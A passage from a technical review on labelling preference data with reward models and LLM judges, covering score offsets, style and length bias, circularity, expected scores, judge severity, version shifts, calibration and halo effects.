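In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) studied more than a million single-turn conversations from the training datasets Tulu and SmolTalk. An LLM rated the quality of each prompt, and the reward model FsfairX scored the responses. In both datasets, responses to clearer and more specific prompts generally scored higher. The researchers suggest that LLMs struggle to answer badly formulated requests well, which would mean the scores reflect a real difference in quality.

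However, each score in that study was FsfairX's score for the stored response minus its score for a reference answer that an LLM had written to the same prompt. If FsfairX adds 5 points to everything on one prompt, the subtraction removes those points. The finding therefore cannot show whether raw scores are comparable across prompts. Differences in these scores between types of task need the same caution, because the scores measure how far responses surpass or fall short of the reference answers.

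The subtraction could be used to remove offsets before the cut, but the labels would then measure quality relative to the reference instead of the absolute quality they are meant to measure. A failed proof would score zero if the reference proof also failed, and so would an excellent summary if the reference summary was equally good.

Djuhera and colleagues also tried selecting data by quality alone. From samples of about 100,000 conversations per dataset, they kept only those with top-rated prompts and good responses. In single-turn conversations, a response counted as good if its score was above the median. A Llama model trained on the resulting 80,000 conversations generally did better than one trained on the Tulu sample, but it did much worse on coding benchmarks. A single cutoff for all tasks could cause this by removing more of some tasks than others, although the filter on prompt quality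 could also have caused it. Their final recipe considered the task as well as quality. Setting a separate cutoff for each prompt or task, discussed later under quantiles, is another way to limit the problem.

The usual benchmarks help little in judging a scorer's level, because most of their tests compare responses to the same prompt. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) come close to a test across prompts with one measure in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, PPE, has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each and a verified record of which responses are correct. They pool the responses across prompts and measure how well a reward model's scores separate correct from incorrect ones. Before pooling, though, they rescale each prompt's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Scores of 2, 4 and 10 on one prompt and −9, −7 and −1 on another both become 0, 0.25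 and 1, which removes the offset between the two prompts.

A developer could estimate how much the offsets matter for a particular scorer by running the same test on raw scores and comparing the two results. The estimate would cover only tasks with verifiable answers, not creative writing or advice.

The most direct evidence is the selection experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, described in the first section, in which the offsets contained information about quality, though they may also have contained a good deal of noise. The harm from removing them varied almost fivefold between models, so the result for one scorer is a poor guide to another.

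### Style, length and taste

A scorer's biases pass into the labels. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, tests for style bias by pairing responses that differ slightly in content and varying how well each is presented. The 3B Skywork model chose the better response 84.1 percent of the time when both were equally well presented, but only 67.8 percent of the time when the worse response was better presented. A polished response with a mistake in it therefore has a fair chance of scoring too high. The 8B model fell only from 95.0 to 86.5 percent, so using the larger scorer is a simple way to reduce this bias.

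Length is a poor sign of quality, at least where answers can be checked. Frick and colleagues tested a naive baseline that favours verbose responses. Given one correct and one incorrect response to the same prompt, it chose the correct one 46 percent of the time on average, and 31 percent of the time on coding problems. Random choice would give 50 percent.

If a reward model is biased toward long responses, the bias does more harm when one score threshold applies to all prompts. When two responses to the same prompt are compared, the bias matters only if their lengths differ. Ranking responses to all prompts together also gives essays an advantage over answers that only need a date, even when both are the right length. A developer can check for this by comparing the average response length in the three classes, first across the whole dataset and then within each type of task.

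Apart from such biases, reward models differ in which responses they score highly. Zollo and colleagues collected eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts from strong LLMs such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and scored them with ten reward models. They then simulated 1,000 users, each of whom ranked the responses by a random weighting of the ten scores. A majority of users shared the same favourite response on only about half of the prompts. On about 60 percent of prompts, at least five of the eight responses were the favourite of at least one user.

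The researchers chose strong LLMs so that the responses would differ more in character than in quality. Reward models probably agree more often about plainly bad responses, so the result is a concern mainly for the upper threshold. Which competent responses count as good may depend on which reward model the developer uses.

### When the scorer has already seen the data

Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on a large share of the public preference data, which developers often want to label. Liu and colleagues do not list every source, but they gathered almost all the popular preference datasets on Hugging Face for a comparison, including HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Fang and colleagues label both of these datasets, so the scorer had probably trained on at least some of the pairs whose responses it later scored. Liu and colleagues removed pairs that shared a sequence of 13 words or word fragments with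 a benchmark prompt, but this protects only the benchmarks, not the datasets that someone might label later.

If the scorer was trained on the same pairs it labels, the labels are less independent of the preferences. Its scores partly repeat the recorded preferences, which the new reward model also trains on directly. Training also widens the gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair, which makes them more likely to land in the good and bad classes than similar responses the scorer has never seen. An annotator's mistake can then enter the new model's training twice, once as a preference and once as a pair of labels. Checking for scores that contradict the recorded preference will not catch such a mistake, because the scorer has learned to score the recorded winner higher.

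Training data can also overlap with test data. PersonalLLM takes 995 of its 10,402 prompts from RewardBench, one of the two benchmarks Fang and colleagues use to test their reward models. A model trained on PersonalLLM may therefore be tested on some prompts from its training data, although with different responses.

### Reward models trained on reward models

When one reward model labels the training data of another, the new model learns partly to imitate the old one. This can help a developer who has only 9,000 pairs, because the new model picks up some of what the scorer learned from 26 million. Random scoring errors tend to average out over many responses, but systematic errors remain. If the scorer overrates polished text, more data only makes the new model copy that bias more exactly. In the main experiments of Fang and colleagues, the new model and the Skywork scorer both start from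 Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so the new model may share the scorer's weaknesses and be less likely to disagree with its mistakes.

PersonalLLM is the clearest case of circularity, because its "annotators" are ten reward models. When Fang and colleagues took quality labels from Skywork, an eleventh reward model, all of the supervision came from reward models. People influenced the result only through those eleven models' training data.

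The eleven models are also not independent of one another. Three of the ten annotators come from the OpenAssistant project and three from another single developer, so a vote of seven to three can reflect fewer than ten independent judgments. FsfairX, another of the ten, was trained on Preference 700K, which Liu and colleagues also used in the first stage of their data curation. Agreement between FsfairX and the Skywork scorer is therefore weak evidence that a response is good.

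Zollo and colleagues built their simulated users to test methods that adapt to individual users, and did not present them as faithful to human behaviour. For such tests, the users mainly need to differ from one another. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on personalised reward models, uses a similar design. It simulates 100 users by giving each a random set of weights over ten reward models, then trains a reward model to predict their preferences.

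Fang and colleagues tested how useful their reward models were for training and selection by scoring the resulting responses with another reward model, UltraRM-13b. If UltraRM-13b and the Skywork scorer both overrate the same style, a model that has learned that style from Skywork's labels will appear to have improved. Their results on PPE Preference are a better check for this shared bias, because the votes in that benchmark came from 6,120 people.

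Circular labelling can work if people check part of the process. In the second stage of the Skywork curation, reward models decided which preference labels to keep or reverse. Human checkers agreed with 86 percent of the labels kept and 92 percent of those reversed. When an older Skywork reward model made the decisions alone, the figures were 69 and 57 percent. The newer models had trained on more data, and one of them had trained only on pairs that people had verified. Fang and colleagues' recipe has no human check between the scorer and the label.

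## Scoring responses with an LLM judge on several dimensions

An external reward model gives each response a single score, and a developer cannot make it weight factual accuracy more heavily than style. An LLM judge takes its criteria from a written prompt, so the developer can choose the dimensions and get a separate rating for each. However, the ratings are whole numbers on a short scale, and many judges use only the upper part of it.

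### The prompt and its six dimensions

Fang and colleagues gave both of their DeepSeek judges the same prompt. Each call contains one user question and one answer, without the competing response. The judge scores the answer on each of the six dimensions, using whole numbers from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent).

| Dimension | What the judge has to assess |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following | How well the answer addresses what the user asked for |
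| Factual correctness | Whether the claims are accurate |
| Completeness | Whether the answer covers the important aspects of the question |
| Clarity | Whether the answer is well organised, readable and unambiguous |
| Conciseness | Whether the answer avoids repetition and padding |
| Safety | Whether the answer avoids harmful, unethical or biased content |

The prompt also tells the judge not to let length, style or position affect the ratings. The warning about position probably comes from a prompt for comparing two responses, since it has no purpose when there is only one. The judge must reply only with a single line of text in JSON format that pairs each dimension's name with its rating. Producing all six ratings in one call, without written reasoning, takes little compute, but it makes it easier for an overall impression to carry over from one rating to the next.

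The prompt requires exactly six keys, but its sample answer has only four, omitting completeness and clarity. Anyone who copies the prompt should add the missing two to the sample. The judges presumably returned all six ratings, since the weighted sum needs them. A judge that followed the sample would omit ratings that carry 30 percent of the total weight, so a script should check for all six and repeat the call if any are missing.

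Combining six ratings gives a finer scale than any one of them. With Fang and colleagues' weights, the aggregate score can take 177 different values between 1 and 10. Even a judge that used only 8, 9 and 10 could produce 37 aggregate scores. Fewer occur in practice because the ratings of one response tend to rise and fall together. Two responses with 9 on every dimension still tie.

Fang and colleagues also measured how often each scorer gave the preferred response the higher score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 86.1 percent of RewardBench pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 81.7 percent, while the small Skywork reward model reached 93.1 percent. On PPE Preference, V4-Pro reached 59.3 percent, V4-Flash 57.6 percent and the Skywork model 66.5 percent.

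Rating responses one at a time may explain a little of the gap. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 90.5 percent on RewardBench when given both responses together, and at best about 88 percent when it rated each separately. A coarse quality label requires a score for a single response, so a developer has to accept this disadvantage.

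### Three ways to read a score

Before an LLM writes a rating, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a number or a fragment of either). The simplest method is to take the score with the highest probability. Fang and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which has this effect.

A developer can also raise the temperature, request the rating several times and average the answers. A third method, the expected score, averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, as Chen and colleagues' reward model does. It takes only one call but requires the token probabilities, which some commercial services do not offer.

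Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities when it rates the clarity of two responses:

| Response | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 8 | 8.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 8 | 7.45 |

The most likely score is 8 for both responses, but their expected scores are 0.85 apart. If clarity were the only dimension and the upper threshold were 8.2, using expected scores would label A good and B normal, while using the most likely scores would label both normal. An average of ten sampled ratings would typically differ from the expected score by about 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B.

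The probabilities could also supply the variation that labels from a fixed score lack. With thresholds at 8 and 9, response A has a 0.90 probability of scoring at least 8 and a 0.40 probability of scoring at least 9. A developer could use these numbers in place of p1 and p2, but they would measure the judge's uncertainty rather than disagreement among people.

The calculation has two pitfalls. In a JSON answer with six ratings, the probabilities for the second rating depend on the first, which the judge has already written. Averaging the ratings from several complete answers avoids this. The other pitfall is that some LLMs write 10 as two tokens, 1 and 0. If such a judge gives 9 and 10 a probability of 0.5 each, a script that reads only the first token counts the 10 as a 1 and returns 5 instead of 9.5.

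The probabilities of the scores also have to be rescaled to add up to 1, by dividing each one by their total. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this step as a softmax, which normally exponentiates a model's raw outputs to turn them into probabilities, but its printed formula exponentiates the probabilities themselves. Taken literally, that formula would turn complete certainty in a score of 90 out of 100 into an expected score of about 51.

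### What the expected score improves

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the judge's most likely score with its expected score in 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test data. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of them. When judges rated single responses from 1 to 9 without writing any reasoning, using the expected score raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0 to 88.0 percent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

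Nearly all of this gain comes from ties, which the researchers counted as half right. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17 percent of pairs and Llama's on 35 percent. On those pairs, the expected score picked the better response 72 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 69 percent for Llama.

Written reasoning reduced the benefit. When the prompt asked for a short explanation before the score, the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities fell from about 10 percent of the scale to 4 percent, because the score largely followed from the explanation. The accuracy of the expected score fell slightly for GPT-4o, to 87.4 percent, and sharply for Llama, to 72.7 percent. The accuracy of the most likely score rose slightly for GPT-4o, from 84.0 to 85.1 percent. Fang and colleagues used the most likely score without written reasoning, which was therefore the least accurate of the four combinations for GPT-4o.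 Newer judges may behave differently, especially those trained to reason at length, which the study did not include.

*TrustJudge* tests whether a judge's scores agree with its direct comparisons. A pair of responses counts as a conflict if the comparison contradicts the scores, or if the scores tie but the judge picks a winner in the comparison. With ordinary scores from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-70B had conflicts on 23.3 percent of pairs and GPT-4o on 28.0 percent. With expected scores on a 100-point scale, computed from the judge's probabilities for each score, the rates fell to 14.9 and 22.6 percent. A simpler weighted sum of the probabilities already lowered them to 15.8 and 23.2 percent, so most of the improvement came from using the probabilities.

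*TrustJudge* produced fewer conflicts, but its scores were not much better. On the five-point scale, they were closer than the ordinary scores to a human-verified reference score in 51.8 percent of cases with Llama-3.1-70B and 50.3 percent with GPT-4o, which is barely better than chance. On the 100-point scale, they were closer in 54.5 and 55.6 percent of cases, respectively.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast. On ten sets of preference pairs, expected scores raised average accuracy from 76 to 80 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74 to 80 percent for Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft. But on datasets that rate single responses to many different prompts, the correlation with the reference ratings hardly changed, going from 0.61 to 0.60 for Llama and staying at 0.59 for Phi-4. The reference ratings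 used a five-point scale, which favours whole-number scores, so this test may understate the benefit of expected scores.

The expected score thus mainly helps decide which of two similar responses is better, and preference pairs already supply that information. A coarse quality label has to add how good a response is in absolute terms, and the evidence that the expected score improves this is weak. It is still worth using when many responses tie near a threshold, because it can break the ties.

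Expected scores can also fail badly. For Qwen3 14B, accuracy on pairs fell from 74 to 64 percent, and the correlation with single ratings fell from 0.53 to 0.29. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities. The two-token problem may also contribute, because Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time. Prometheus, a model trained for judging, did not follow the prompt and produced no usable scores. Before labelling a whole dataset, a developer should compare expected scores with the judge's written ratings on a small sample.

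Girrbach and colleagues also asked the judge whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. This question resembles the one behind the upper anchor label, but most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The correlation with single ratings was 0.53 for Llama, lower than with either kind of numerical score.

### Crowding and ties

Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges rate the preferred and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. The preferred responses often averaged above 8. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, another model trained for judging, gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8.

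When the thresholds are quantiles, generous scoring alone doesn't affect the labels. If a judge scored every response 2 points lower, the thresholds would also drop by 2 and every label would stay the same. But a judge that uses few distinct scores can make the classes much larger or smaller than intended, because a large group of responses with the same score must all fall on one side of a threshold.

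For four of the judges, the table shows the percentage of pairs in which each scored the preferred response higher (right), equal (tied) or lower (wrong). GPT-4 had decided which response was preferred.

| Judge | Right, tied and wrong on a 5-point scale | Right, tied and wrong on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1, 42.5 and 7.4 | 61.2, 27.1 and 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7, 51.8 and 12.5 | 38.9, 44.2 and 16.9 |
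| Qwen3 32B | 37.1, 51.4 and 11.5 | 49.8, 27.9 and 22.3 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9, 69.0 and 14.1 | 34.3, 33.8 and 31.9 |

The longer scale reduced ties for every judge, but the extra distinctions were not always informative. For Llama 3 70B, right answers rose by 11.1 points and wrong ones by 4.3. For InternLM2.5 20B, ties fell by 35.2 points, but right and wrong answers rose by almost equal amounts, so its extra distinctions were about as accurate as chance. A low tie rate is therefore not enough to show that a judge can tell responses apart.

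These judges gave one overall rating, so a weighted sum of six ratings should produce fewer ties. A developer can check this by counting how many responses share each aggregate score, particularly near the 25th and 75th percentiles.

How tightly scores cluster depends on the judge. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang et al., 2026) tested LLM judges on research-level mathematics. Each problem had one expert solution and nine LLM solutions, four correct and five wrong. The judges wrote a critique and then gave a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged 64 such scores per solution.

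The judge Qwen3-235B scored 53 percent of the wrong solutions and 90 percent of the correct LLM-written ones above its average for the problem. That puts more than six of the ten solutions above the average, which is possible only if a few low scores pull the average down. Son and colleagues describe this judge's scoring as overconfident. Qwen3-235B placed 80.0 percent of the correct solutions in the top five, against 76.9 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, but was worse at separating correct solutions from wrong ones overall.

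More samples would not have solved this, because averages of eight scores were already generally within half a point of the 64-score average, so there was little random variation left to remove.

### Scales, descriptions and reference answers

Moving from 5 points to 10 helps most judges, but a much longer scale adds less. Wang, Zhang and Choi extended their scale from 9 points to 99. With GPT-4o's most likely scores, ties rose slightly, to 20 percent of pairs, and accuracy fell from 84.0 to 81.7 percent. Llama's ties fell from 35 to 24 percent, but its accuracy did not improve. Expected scores did not improve either. *TrustJudge* found fewer conflicts with 100 points, but compared with a five-point scale. With six dimensions and ten points for each, there is little reason to use a longer scale.

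Fang and colleagues describe only the two ends of their scale, so the judge has to infer what a 6 or an 8 means. A prompt in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) instead describes four levels of instruction-following. For example, a response that gives one example when the question asks for three is "Partially Adhered". The next level down, "Basically Adhered", is for responses that miss the main requirements. The descriptions are needed because the names alone would not make that order clear.

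To make coarse quality labels, a developer could write descriptions of the borders between bad, normal and good. Each score would then mean the same thing regardless of the other responses in the dataset. But dividing the scores at quantiles would discard that meaning, and using only three or four score levels would bring back tied scores.

A reference answer gives the judge something to compare a response with. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that judges without one score generously because most responses look strong in isolation, although they did not rerun the test with references. A reference should help most with factual correctness, where the judge otherwise relies on its own knowledge. In the mathematics study, the gap between the scores of correct and wrong solutions shrank sharply on problems that the judge model could rarely solve.

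When no reference exists, related problems with known answers can sometimes be used instead. Son and colleagues showed a model each candidate solution and measured how well the model then solved related problems. With GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the chance of ranking a correct solution above a wrong one from 71 to 80 percent. The method suits difficult mathematics better than everyday requests, because someone has to find or write the related problems.

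A developer with some human ratings can also use them to correct a judge's scores. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) fits a regression that predicts the human rating from the judge's score and a numerical representation of its written explanation. If the labels are cut at quantiles, stretching or shifting the scores would not change them, because the responses would stay in the same order. Only the explanation can change the labels, for example by separating two responses that both received an 8. Fang and colleagues' prompt would have to be changed to ask for an explanation, because it allows the judge to write only the ratings.

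## Consistency and biases of LLM judges

A judge is repeatable if it gives a response the same score on every run. Its scores are valid if they reflect how good the responses are. A repeatable judge can still give invalid scores, and extra runs then repeat the same mistakes. If coarse quality labels are set by thresholds at quantiles, they depend only on the order of the scores, so a judge's errors can change the labels only if they change that order.

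### Repeatability and validity

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, by having each score 300 responses from 0 to 100 three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the responses, and Qwen for 92.3 percent. Yet Llama's scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the average rating from nine people and missed it by 28 points, while Qwen's had a correlation of 0.34 and missed it by 19 points. Both judges are weak by current standards, so these results don't show how large the gap between consistency and agreement with people is for newer models.

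The pattern also appears in later models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges that compared two responses at a time. Qwen3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16 judges they tested for repeatability, with a coefficient of 0.992 out of 1. Yet it chose the response in one position 69 percent of the time. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen that position 50 percent of the time. A judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Position cannot bias a judge that rates one response at a time, but any other fixed error would repeat just as consistently.

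Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement with people makes a judge look better than it is. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chat responses, the judges matched the human choice on 79 to 85 percent of pairs, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance, their explanation for the gap, accounts for only a small part of it. If guessing would match one time in three, 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Much of the rest probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie and kappa apparently includes them. If so, the judges are poor at recognising when two responses are equally good, and such pairs often ought to receive the same coarse label.

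Validity also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. A good result on chat preferences is therefore weak evidence that a judge can rate factual correctness.

Consistency is more informative when something irrelevant changes between runs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had 13 judges compare every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, then repeated the comparisons with the two answers in the opposite order. Judges that gave contradictory verdicts less often were also more accurate on two benchmarks with known answers, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89. For single responses, a comparable test is to reword the scoring prompt, which should not change the scores.

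### The essay-scoring audit

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied the methods examination boards have long used to study differences between human markers to 12 LLM judges from four providers. The judges scored 2,377 essays, of which 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. ENEM essays are scored on five competencies, with a total from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English school essays that two trained raters had each scored. Every judge scored every essay three times, except for one judge that became unavailable before the English part. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

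The twelve LLM judges differed widely in severity, which is how low or high a judge tends to score compared with other judges. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. However, the judges' correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores constant differences in score, so choosing a judge by correlation alone would miss these differences in severity.

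On the English essays, the most and least severe judges differed by 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while the two trained raters differed by about 1 percent. Because the range across 11 judges will naturally exceed the gap between two people, Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

The design allowed Sunkavalli to split the variation in the Portuguese scores into its sources:

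| Source of variation | Share of the total, in percent |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between essay topics | 60.2 |
| Overall severity of each judge | 16.7 |
| Changes in a judge's severity from topic to topic | 1.0 |
| A judge's particular view of a particular essay | 14.3 |
| Differences between runs of the same judge on the same essay | 7.8 |

Averaging several runs reduces only the value in the last row, from 7.8 to 2.6 with three runs. It doesn't affect the 32 percent in the three rows above. The judges needed few runs to be repeatable. Nine reached a reliability of 0.80 with one run and the other three with two, even though Sunkavalli used a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness.

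Accuracy was harder to obtain. Sunkavalli compared the best judge's typical error with the typical difference between the two trained raters on each of the four sets of English essays. The judge's error was smaller than that difference on one set and larger on three. On the first set, for instance, the judge's typical error was 0.85 points on a six-point scale, while the two raters typically differed by 0.63 points.

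The findings come from school essays, and the judges could not write out their reasoning before scoring. The Portuguese human scores came from commercial correction platforms, with one set per essay, so the zero point is uncertain, but the 219-point spread does not depend on it.

### Which errors a quantile cut removes

The largest judge effect in the audit disappears when one judge scores the whole dataset and the quantile thresholds are computed from that judge's scores, because the thresholds then move with the scores. Chen and colleagues instead assigned classes by fixed score intervals, which don't move, so a severe judge would have given them more bad labels and a lenient judge more good labels.

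Squeezing scores towards the middle also does no harm, as long as better responses still score higher and few scores tie. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below them for the strongest fifth. Errors in the human scores exaggerate this pattern, because the top fifth includes essays that the human raters overrated. A comparison with the second English rater, whose errors were independent, showed squeezing on two sets of essays, none on the third and the opposite on the fourth.

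Other errors change the order of the responses and pass into the labels:

| Error | Small example | Result when the cuts use the judge's own scores |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform severity | Every response scores 2 points too low | No label changes |
| Mixed judges or versions | A second judge, 2 points stricter, scores half the responses | That half gets too many bad labels and the other half too many good ones |
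| Severity by topic | Poems score 1 point too low, while scores for code are right | Some good poems become normal |
| Halo | A charming reply with a wrong date gets 8 for factual correctness instead of 3 | The aggregate score is too high |
| Self-preference | The judge adds 0.2 points to responses from its own model family | Borderline responses from that family move up a class |
| Length bias | The longer of two equally good answers scores 0.5 points higher | Borderline long answers move up a class |
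| Prompt effects | Listing the scale from top to bottom turns a 7 into an 8 | Labels near a threshold depend on the layout of the prompt |

### Version changes

Severity matters again when a dataset contains scores from different judges, and a new version of the same model counts as a different judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models on the Portuguese essays. The table gives each model's average difference from the human scores, with shifts calculated before rounding.

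| Older and newer model | Older | Newer | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they did not all go in the same direction, so a developer cannot predict the next shift from the last. Agreement with people also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change.

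A shift of 133 points is 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. Suppose the older version scores a random half of a dataset, the newer version scores the other half, and each version's scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation as the human scores. If the thresholds are the 25th and 75th percentiles of all the scores combined, 36 percent of the responses that the older version scored would count as good, compared with 14 percent of those that the newer version scored. This whole difference is an error, because the two halves are equally good.

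If responses were randomly assigned to the two versions, setting label cutoffs separately for each version's scores solves the problem. But if the older version scored coding tasks and the newer one scored poems, separate cutoffs would also erase any real difference in quality between the two groups. In that case, both versions need to score a common set of responses, and the average difference between their scores on that set can then be added to the scores of the version that scored lower.

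The same common set can also be used to detect shifts in a judge's scores. Sunkavalli simulated a monitor that rescores 20 fixed essays and tests whether their average score has changed. It detected each of four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 5 percent. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays. The monitor requires no human scores. It is most useful with hosted models, because a provider can change the model without changing its name. Providers can also withdraw a model, as happened with Sonnet 4 during the study. Saving the weights of an open model avoids both problems.

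### Calibration on a small human-scored sample

Calibration corrects a judge using the differences between its scores and human scores on a small sample. The simplest correction subtracts the average difference. Sunkavalli found that the typical error, averaged over the 12 judges, was 191 points without calibration, 167 with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Ten essays gave about three quarters of the improvement that 100 did. A straight-line correction, which can stretch the scale as well as shift it, reduced the error to 154.

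When labels are cut at quantiles, calibration helps only if a developer merges judges, corrects each task type separately, or sets thresholds on the human scale.

Sunkavalli tested the last of these with a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 and Nova Lite, a cheap judge that scores severely. Without calibration, 56 percent of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on the judge's, and 1 percent did the reverse. After calibration with 100 essays, the figures were 10 and 16 percent, so the judge still put about a quarter of the essays on the wrong side of the mark.

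Another method replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile. This is the closest method to quantile cuts, and it also left 28 percent of the essays on the wrong side of the threshold. That figure roughly indicates how many errors remain once severity is corrected, although Nova Lite had the lowest correlation with human scores in the audit, and the human scores contain errors too. Coarse quality labels have two such thresholds, each with its own errors.

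### Severity that varies by topic

A judge may be strict about poems and lenient about code, in which case using one pair of thresholds for the whole dataset labels too many poems as bad. On the Portuguese essays, differences in severity between topics made up only 1.0 percent of the variation, but all eight topics came from the same exam and shared a marking scheme.

Judges' severity shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores between the Portuguese and the English essays. The two sets also differed in language, age group, scale and marking scheme, so the shift cannot be attributed to topic alone. In a separate test on the same Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five sub-scores, and this alone shifted severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations. Datasets for reward models mix tasks that differ far more than eight essay topics do,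 though they usually use a single scoring prompt. The audit does not show how large the shifts in severity are in such datasets.

Calibrating by task type would answer this for a particular dataset. If people score 30 coding answers and 30 poems, and the judge scores the coding answers 0.2 points too low and the poems 1.2 points too low, adding those amounts before the cut removes the poems' 1-point disadvantage. Unlike a single correction for the whole dataset, separate corrections change labels. Sunkavalli advises against applying a correction from one kind of task to another.

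### Halo

The halo effect occurs when a judge's overall impression of a response affects scores meant for separate dimensions. In the example of the charming reply with the wrong date, the judge gives factual correctness an 8 instead of a 3. Fang and colleagues give this dimension a weight of 0.25, so the aggregate score rises by 1.25 points. The two thresholds in the first section's worked example are only 1.75 points apart.

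High correlations between dimensions don't prove halo, because good writers often do well on everything. In the human ratings of HelpSteer2, correctness and overall helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, and some of that may be real. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each sub-score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the judge's sub-score minus the predicted one. For example, if the model predicts 120 out of 200 for both grammar and argument and a judge gives 160 for each, both residuals are +40. If a judge's residuals on different competencies rise and fall together across essays, its overall impression of each essay is probably responsible. The halo measure is the average correlation between residuals across all pairs of competencies.

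Sunkavalli had the 12 judges score two of the English essay sets on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed judges and raters together. The median judge had less halo than either rater on both sets, at 0.19 against 0.36 and 0.47 on one, and 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. No judge exceeded the more halo-prone rater on either set. The planned comparison had made the judges look worse than people, with an average halo of 0.26 against 0.15, but the judges had scored Portuguese essays and the human raters had scored the English ones under different marking schemes.

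There is thus no credible evidence that LLM judges show more halo than trained people, but the measure depends heavily on which scores are analysed together. The same human raters had values between 0 and 0.26 in an analysis of their scores alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 in the joint analysis. Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after the first was unfavourable to the LLM judges, and considers the question unresolved.

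Scoring each dimension in a separate call can reduce halo. Sunkavalli had six inexpensive judges score 125 Portuguese essays this way, one competency per call, so that a judge could not see its other sub-scores. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Using this method with Fang and colleagues' six dimensions would require six requests per response, each containing the full prompt and response.

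Reducing halo does not necessarily make scores more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three LLM judges score data from seven benchmarks with human labels, both one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once. Either way, the judges agreed with one another more than with people on every set with graded scales. Scoring each criterion in a separate call is most worthwhile when the individual ratings matter, for example when factual correctness has a large weight.

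### When one dimension influences another

Even when a judge rates one quality in a separate call, it can still let other qualities affect the score. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) gives the example of a judge that was asked to rate a news summary's relevance and lowered the score partly because the summary was disjointed, which is a matter of coherence.

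Li and Chaturvedi's measure compares two groups of texts. In one group, the human score on the tested dimension is close to the text's scores on other dimensions, and in the other it is far from them, as with a fluent summary full of factual errors. A judge that mixes up dimensions should do much worse on the second group. They calculate the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores in each group and take the difference. They balance the groups to have the same mix of human scores on the tested dimension.

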